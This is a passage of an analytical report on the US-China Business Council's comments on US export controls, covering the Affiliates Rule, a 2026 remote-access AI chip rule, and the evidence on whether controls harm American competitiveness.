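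In September 2025 BIS tried to stop listed companies from buying through subsidiaries. Its Affiliates Rule, which took effect immediately, extended the restrictions to companies owned 50 percent or more by listed organisations. The council accepted the aim, but estimated that the rule covered more than 20,000 additional Chinese entities. In its *USCBC Comment on Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates*, filed that autumn, the council said companies were halting harmless sales because they could not find out who owned their customers. The Treasury Department uses a similar ownership test for financial sanctions, but the council pointed out that Treasury works from a single list and gathers ownership information itself.

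The council asked for a 120-day stay, backdated to 29 September. It also wanted companies to be liable only if they knew about the ownership, with a year's protection for those that had made "commercially reasonable" checks. Finally, it wanted BIS to publish data on affiliates. If the required checks were lax, a knowledge standard would reward exporters who avoid finding out about ownership. Published data would help honest companies without creating that problem, though it could never be complete.

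BIS suspended the rule for a year from 10 November 2025, much longer than the council had requested. The suspension was part of a trade deal in which China agreed to suspend its new export controls on rare earths and related measures, according to Skadden's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025). The comments may have added to the pressure, but the deal is enough to explain the suspension.

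Across these comments, the council always said it supported protecting national security, and it kept asking for narrow scope, coordination with allies, attention to foreign availability and time to prepare. In September 2026, Sean Stein, the council's current president, still wanted governments to define national security narrowly and transparently, according to 任 (2026), in *Stabile Beziehungen zwischen China und den USA schaffen weltweit Klarheit*, a Chinese state media report in German. But the council became more critical of existing controls. In 2019 it warned that badly designed controls could help foreign competitors, and by 2025 it said they had done so.

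### The position in December 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) relaxed one part of the chip controls in January 2026. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial for licences to export certain chips to China with case-by-case review. In *Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (Zheng, 2026), published in August, the council still criticised how BIS handled licences, citing long delays and fewer meetings with the bureau's advisory committees. It also said that the suspended Affiliates Rule had left companies "in limbo".

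That uncertainty continues because in November BIS extended the suspension only until 10 January 2027. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) states that BIS did not consider the public comments on the rule when it made this decision, but will do so in later rulemaking. The council's proposals for changing the rule therefore remain unanswered more than a year after it took effect.

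The same month, BIS imposed the kind of cloud control that the council had warned about. It announced the rule on 15 November in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the agency's current term for AI. According to the announcement, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, so companies that consulted only BIS may have had little chance to influence it.

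The rule, which took effect on 19 November, applies to data centres worldwide. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies that are based, or have a parent company, in China or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS set the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. That is about 760 Nvidia H100 chips, by Nvidia's published specifications. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator cannot stay below the threshold by dividing a customer's work between them. Operators already serving such customers above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence or "face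 future export restrictions".

BIS also used the rule to require licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, citing the risk of diversion. It exempted many American-owned buyers. BIS also formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights.

The rule meets few of the council's four requests on cloud computing. BIS had asked about the idea in 2023 but did not take comments on the text before the rule took effect. Its announcement mentions neither an economic assessment nor an agreement with allies. The threshold exempts smaller customers, so the control is narrower than a ban on all Chinese users. But above it, the rule applies to every company with a Chinese parent, whether or not officials have identified a security risk. The rule also depends on where a company is headquartered, the test the council had called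 vague. BIS had already confirmed in May 2026 that its chip controls cover overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

A broader control makes sense here because a Chinese company that rents chips abroad gets much of the benefit of importing them, and BIS cannot easily see how the company uses them. A list limited to known military users would miss most of that activity. The council's warning about foreign cloud companies applies more to those that can offer comparable chips from another supplier than to those that use American chips, which the rule also covers.

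*Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) described the rule as the first policy response to a scandal involving Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang. Stein discussed the affair on 17 November in an interview with the Chinese news outlet Caixin (*专访美中贸易全国委员会会长谭森*, 2026). "The things Congress does best are nothing and overreacting," he said, and he saw signs that it was about to overreact. The council does not appear to have commented publicly on the remote-access rule by early December. BIS is accepting comments on it until 19 January 2027, nine days after the suspension of the Affiliates Rule is due to end.

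## Does the evidence support the council's warning about competitiveness?

The council warned that export controls would cause American companies to lose sales to foreign rivals. It expected the lost revenue to reduce American research and weaken the country's technological lead, and with it national security. There is good evidence for the lost sales and some evidence that rivals benefit. Studies have not found the predicted fall in research, and recent estimates suggest that strict controls on AI chips would widen the American lead in computing power for at least a few years.

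### What the council's surveys measured

The council relies mainly on its annual member survey. Companies know which orders they lost and often know who won them, so their answers are useful evidence. But in its comments to BIS, the council has cited results from two different survey questions, and they do not form a single trend.

The first question was about US-China tensions in general. In the US-China Business Council's *Member Survey 2022*, 45 percent of companies reported "lost sales due to customer uncertainty of continued supply" as an impact of "US-China trade tensions". The council ran the survey in June 2022, four months before the first big chip rule, so the result cannot measure that rule's effect. The council still quoted the figure in its comment on the rule.

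The figure for 2023 was 51 percent. A third of the companies surveyed were in services, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US Firms Reducing Investment in China, New Survey Finds* (2023). When the US-China Business Council quoted the result to BIS, it acknowledged that such trends were "not solely attributable to export controls". It added that some technology companies had lost sales because customers expected controls that BIS never imposed.

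In 2025 the US-China Business Council began citing survey answers about the controls themselves. The survey includes the question "Has your company been impacted by US export controls and sanctions?", followed by one about the main impacts. Early that year, the council told BIS that 48 percent of respondents had lost sales to Chinese competitors because of export controls, and 30 percent to international competitors. That autumn, it put the figures at 56 and 49 percent, respectively.

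Those percentages almost certainly cover only the companies that controls had affected. In the US-China Business Council's *Member Survey 2024* (2024), the source of the 48 percent, only 44 percent of companies said that controls or sanctions had affected them. In *Member Survey 2025*, the 56 percent appears in a chart with another figure that Sullivan (2025) describes as a share of "companies affected by export controls". By writing "respondents" in its comments, the council made the losses sound about twice as common as they were.

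Sullivan (2026), in *Member Survey 2026*, is clearer, and gives 61 and 47 percent of affected companies.

| Survey | Respondents | Lost sales because customers doubted supply | Affected by US controls or sanctions | Of those affected, lost sales to Chinese competitors | Of those affected, lost sales to other foreign competitors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | 117 | 45% | Not quoted | Not quoted | Not quoted |
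| June–July 2023 | 117 | 51% | Not quoted | Not quoted | Not quoted |
| June–July 2024 | About 140 | 45% | 44% | 48% | 30% |
| March–May 2025 | 130 | 50% | About 40% | 56% | 49% |
| February–March 2026 | 175 | 56% (reworded to include policy restrictions) | 46% | 61% | 47% |

The share of responding companies that lost sales to Chinese competitors because of controls rose from about a fifth in 2024 to a little over a quarter in 2026. That is a substantial share, but different companies may have answered each year, and those hurt by controls had more reason to reply. In 2025, fewer than half of the council's members took part. Members also know when they answer that the council uses the results to argue for looser controls.

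The annual surveys do not record how much revenue companies lost. Zheng asked about this in July 2026, in a smaller survey about licence delays, and reported that 36 percent of companies had lost at least tens of millions of dollars. Thirty-one companies took part, but probably only 11 answered that part of the survey, because its percentages are all multiples of one eleventh. The 36 percent would then be four companies.

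Some of these losses come from slow licensing rather than the scope of the controls. According to BIS figures that Zheng cites, the average licence took 62 days to process in 2025, up from 38 in 2023. The government could reduce those losses by hiring more licensing officers, without removing anything from the control list.

### The New York Fed study

The council also says American suppliers lost $130 billion in market value, citing a study from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. In that study, *Securing Technological Leadership?*, Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) examined what happened to American companies when BIS put their Chinese customers on the Entity List or one of two similar lists. They matched the lists to a database of suppliers and customers, then compared affected suppliers with American companies of similar size in the same industry that exported to China but not to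 the listed customers.

The stock market estimate covers 156 affected suppliers between 2010 and 2022. It measures how far each share price moved beyond what general market movements would predict, from 10 trading days before the announcement to 20 days after. The average abnormal fall was 2.5 percent, or $857 million per supplier and about $130 billion in total.

The study also found that over the next three years, affected suppliers had lower revenue, profits and employment than similar companies. They were also more likely to drop Chinese customers that BIS had not listed, perhaps because they feared that those customers would resell to listed ones. This supports the council's complaint that controls discourage lawful trade. The suppliers did not replace the lost customers with new ones in the United States or in friendly countries.

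The $130 billion figure has limits that the council did not mention. It measures a change in the companies' market value, not lost sales. The US-China Business Council attributed it to "US export controls on semiconductors", but the study covers listings of Chinese customers in several industries, including telecommunications and transport. Its stock market sample ends in 2022, so it provides little evidence about the later chip rules. The researchers could also match only 92 of the 732 listed Chinese organisations to American suppliers. Still, the study is much better evidence that controls cost American companies money than the council's surveys are, because it has a comparison group and does not depend on what companies choose to report.

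### Who takes the sales

Crosignani and colleagues also found support for the council's claim that rivals benefit. Listed Chinese companies formed new relationships with Chinese suppliers, and foreign suppliers not subject to the American controls earned more revenue. The researchers cite ASML, a Dutch company whose lithography machines print circuits onto chips. Chinese companies bought more of these machines until the Dutch government, under American pressure, restricted their export.

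Trade figures also support the warning, though less clearly. Sullivan notes that China's direct imports of American chipmaking equipment fell by more than 34 percent in 2025, while Japanese and Dutch suppliers gained. But China's imports from Singapore and Malaysia also surged, and the news article that the survey cites is about China buying American tools through Southeast Asia. American suppliers therefore probably lost fewer sales than the fall in direct imports suggests.

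American companies would have lost some of this business even without controls. In the 2026 survey, 65 percent of companies named competition from Chinese firms as a main restraint on their profits in China, while 19 percent named US government policy. Controls may have strengthened some of these competitors, but the survey does not separate that effect from the effects of Chinese subsidies, lower prices or better products.

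### Has American research suffered?

The council's argument about research is plausible, because profits from China pay for some of it. In Sullivan's 2026 survey, 46 percent of companies said they reinvested profits from China in global operations and research. In its early 2025 comment, the council said members had reported layoffs and cuts to research, but it gave no figures for either. The closest figure in its surveys is from 2024, when 19 percent of affected companies, or about 8 percent of all respondents, reported delays to product planning and development.

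A company that loses revenue may not cut its research. If it expects a new product to sell, it can borrow or use money from other markets. The New York Fed researchers found no significant fall in capital expenditure, such as spending on buildings and equipment. *The Anatomy of Export Controls* (2024), a summary of their study published by Liberty Street Economics, suggests that controls affect short-term profits more than long-term investment opportunities. Capital expenditure is not the same as research spending, but the result does not support the council's prediction.

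Two studies looked at innovation more directly. CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* reports no impact from recent American chip controls, using research spending as one indicator of a company's capacity to innovate. In *The Implications of Semiconductor Export Controls on the Innovation Activity*, Compton (2026) compared companies exposed to the October 2022 controls with others and found no significant effect on research spending or on a measure of intangible assets that includes patents. Compton's paper is an undergraduate thesis and deserves less weight, but its findings agree with the CSIS result.

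These findings do not rule out harm, because the studies could have missed a small effect and companies may take years to change their research plans. Controls much wider than today's could also do more damage. *Decoupling Risks* (2025), a report from the technology policy think tank ITIF, models a complete separation of American chip companies from the Chinese market and advises keeping controls to a minimum. But ITIF calls this scenario hypothetical and says the actual controls are limited, so its model is not evidence that they have already reduced research.

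### Did the controls speed up Chinese self-sufficiency?

In an early 2025 comment, the council blamed controls for speeding up China's drive for self-sufficiency in chips, but also said that China had pursued that goal since the 1960s. Controls can speed up a policy that they did not start, but China would have kept trying to replace American chips without them, so the council cannot attribute all of China's recent progress to the controls.

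The best evidence for an acceleration comes from a 2007 American restriction on dual-use goods with military applications in China, which Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied in *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*. They compared goods that the rule covered with goods that it narrowly excluded. Chinese companies affected by the rule imported much less of the controlled goods, but their research spending rose by 49.1 percent and their patenting by 41.3 percent. This result fits the council's argument well. However, more research and patents do not guarantee a competitive product, especially in advanced chips, where a company also needs equipment that few companies can make.

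Other evidence suggests several causes. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* reports that Chinese buyers of older types of chips are switching to domestic suppliers to hedge against future controls, but also because of government pressure and improvements in domestic chips. In the council's 2024 survey, 71 percent of companies attributed their Chinese competitors' progress to a combination of industrial policy and market factors. Export controls were not among the answer choices.

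CSIS also cites a forecast by the research firm TrendForce that Chinese suppliers would have half of China's AI chip market in 2026. That would be a large gain for them, but market share can rise because domestic production grows or because foreign chips are harder to buy. The total computing power Chinese companies have is a better measure of whether the controls are holding China back.

### The American lead in computing power

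Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, estimates how the computing power installed in the United States compares with the total available to Chinese companies under two policies. Under the looser policy, Chinese companies could rent American chips through large American cloud companies. Under the stricter one, the United States would enforce its controls on remote access and smuggling, and withdraw licences to sell Nvidia's H200 chip to China.

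With looser controls, the American lead would peak at 7 times China's computing power in 2027. Strict enforcement would raise it to 12 times in the same year. By 2030, the lead would depend heavily on how many chips China could make for itself:

| American lead in 2030 | China struggles to expand chip production | China expands chip production successfully |
|---|---|---|
| Looser controls | 5 times | 3 times |
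| Stricter controls | 17 times | 5 times |

For any given level of Chinese production, stricter controls leave the United States further ahead. The council would object that strict controls encourage China to produce more. Suppose strict controls caused China to succeed when it would have struggled under looser ones. The estimates put the US lead in 2030 at 5 times in both cases, and strict controls would still have produced a larger lead in the years before. On these numbers, controls could backfire by 2030 only if they raised Chinese production by more than the difference between those two cases, although they could still backfire later.

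Looser controls might not slow China down much either. Rhodium Group says Beijing is trying to become self-reliant by doing without American chips. It expects this effort to continue if Washington wavers between the two policies, which Rhodium considers the most likely outcome. These projections assume that the US government can stop smuggling and unregulated remote access, which it has not managed so far. They are also projections of computing power, and a country with less of it may still build good AI systems or use them effectively in its armed forces.

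There is less evidence about how controls have affected the Chinese companies that BIS has listed. In January 2026, Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa wrote in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* that few empirical studies had examined the effect on those companies' finances.

### Why business costs cannot settle the question

A control that works will cost American companies sales, because it is meant to stop them from selling something. Sullivan overlooks this in arguing that the 2026 survey results "confirm that export controls are failing" to deny China American technology. If a Chinese customer buys from someone else, the control has still kept the American product from that customer. It has failed only if the substitute is good enough to serve the same purpose, and the annual survey has no question about that.

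In Zheng's smaller survey, 82 percent of companies said their pending licences covered items with comparable foreign alternatives. If they are right, those controls do little for security and the council has a strong case for removing them. But the 82 percent was probably only nine companies, which were judging their competitors' products and had an interest in the answer.

Even a complete account of the costs would not include the controls' benefit to national security, which Crosignani and colleagues did not try to estimate. They cite theoretical work in which a dominant country can be right to impose controls that reduce its own companies' value, and a model in which comprehensive chip restrictions leave the country that imposes them better off. They suggest combining controls with policies that increase domestic demand for the restricted products, which would reduce the cost to suppliers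 while keeping the controls in place.

For AI, the benefit of export controls depends partly on how much a temporary lead is worth. According to Rhodium Group, supporters of tighter controls think AI systems may soon be able to build their own successors without human help, which could give the leading country a decisive advantage. If they are right, delaying China by a few years would justify a large loss of sales. Opponents, including Jensen Huang, expect more gradual progress and think the United States would gain more by keeping China dependent on American chips. The council's surveys cannot show which side is right.
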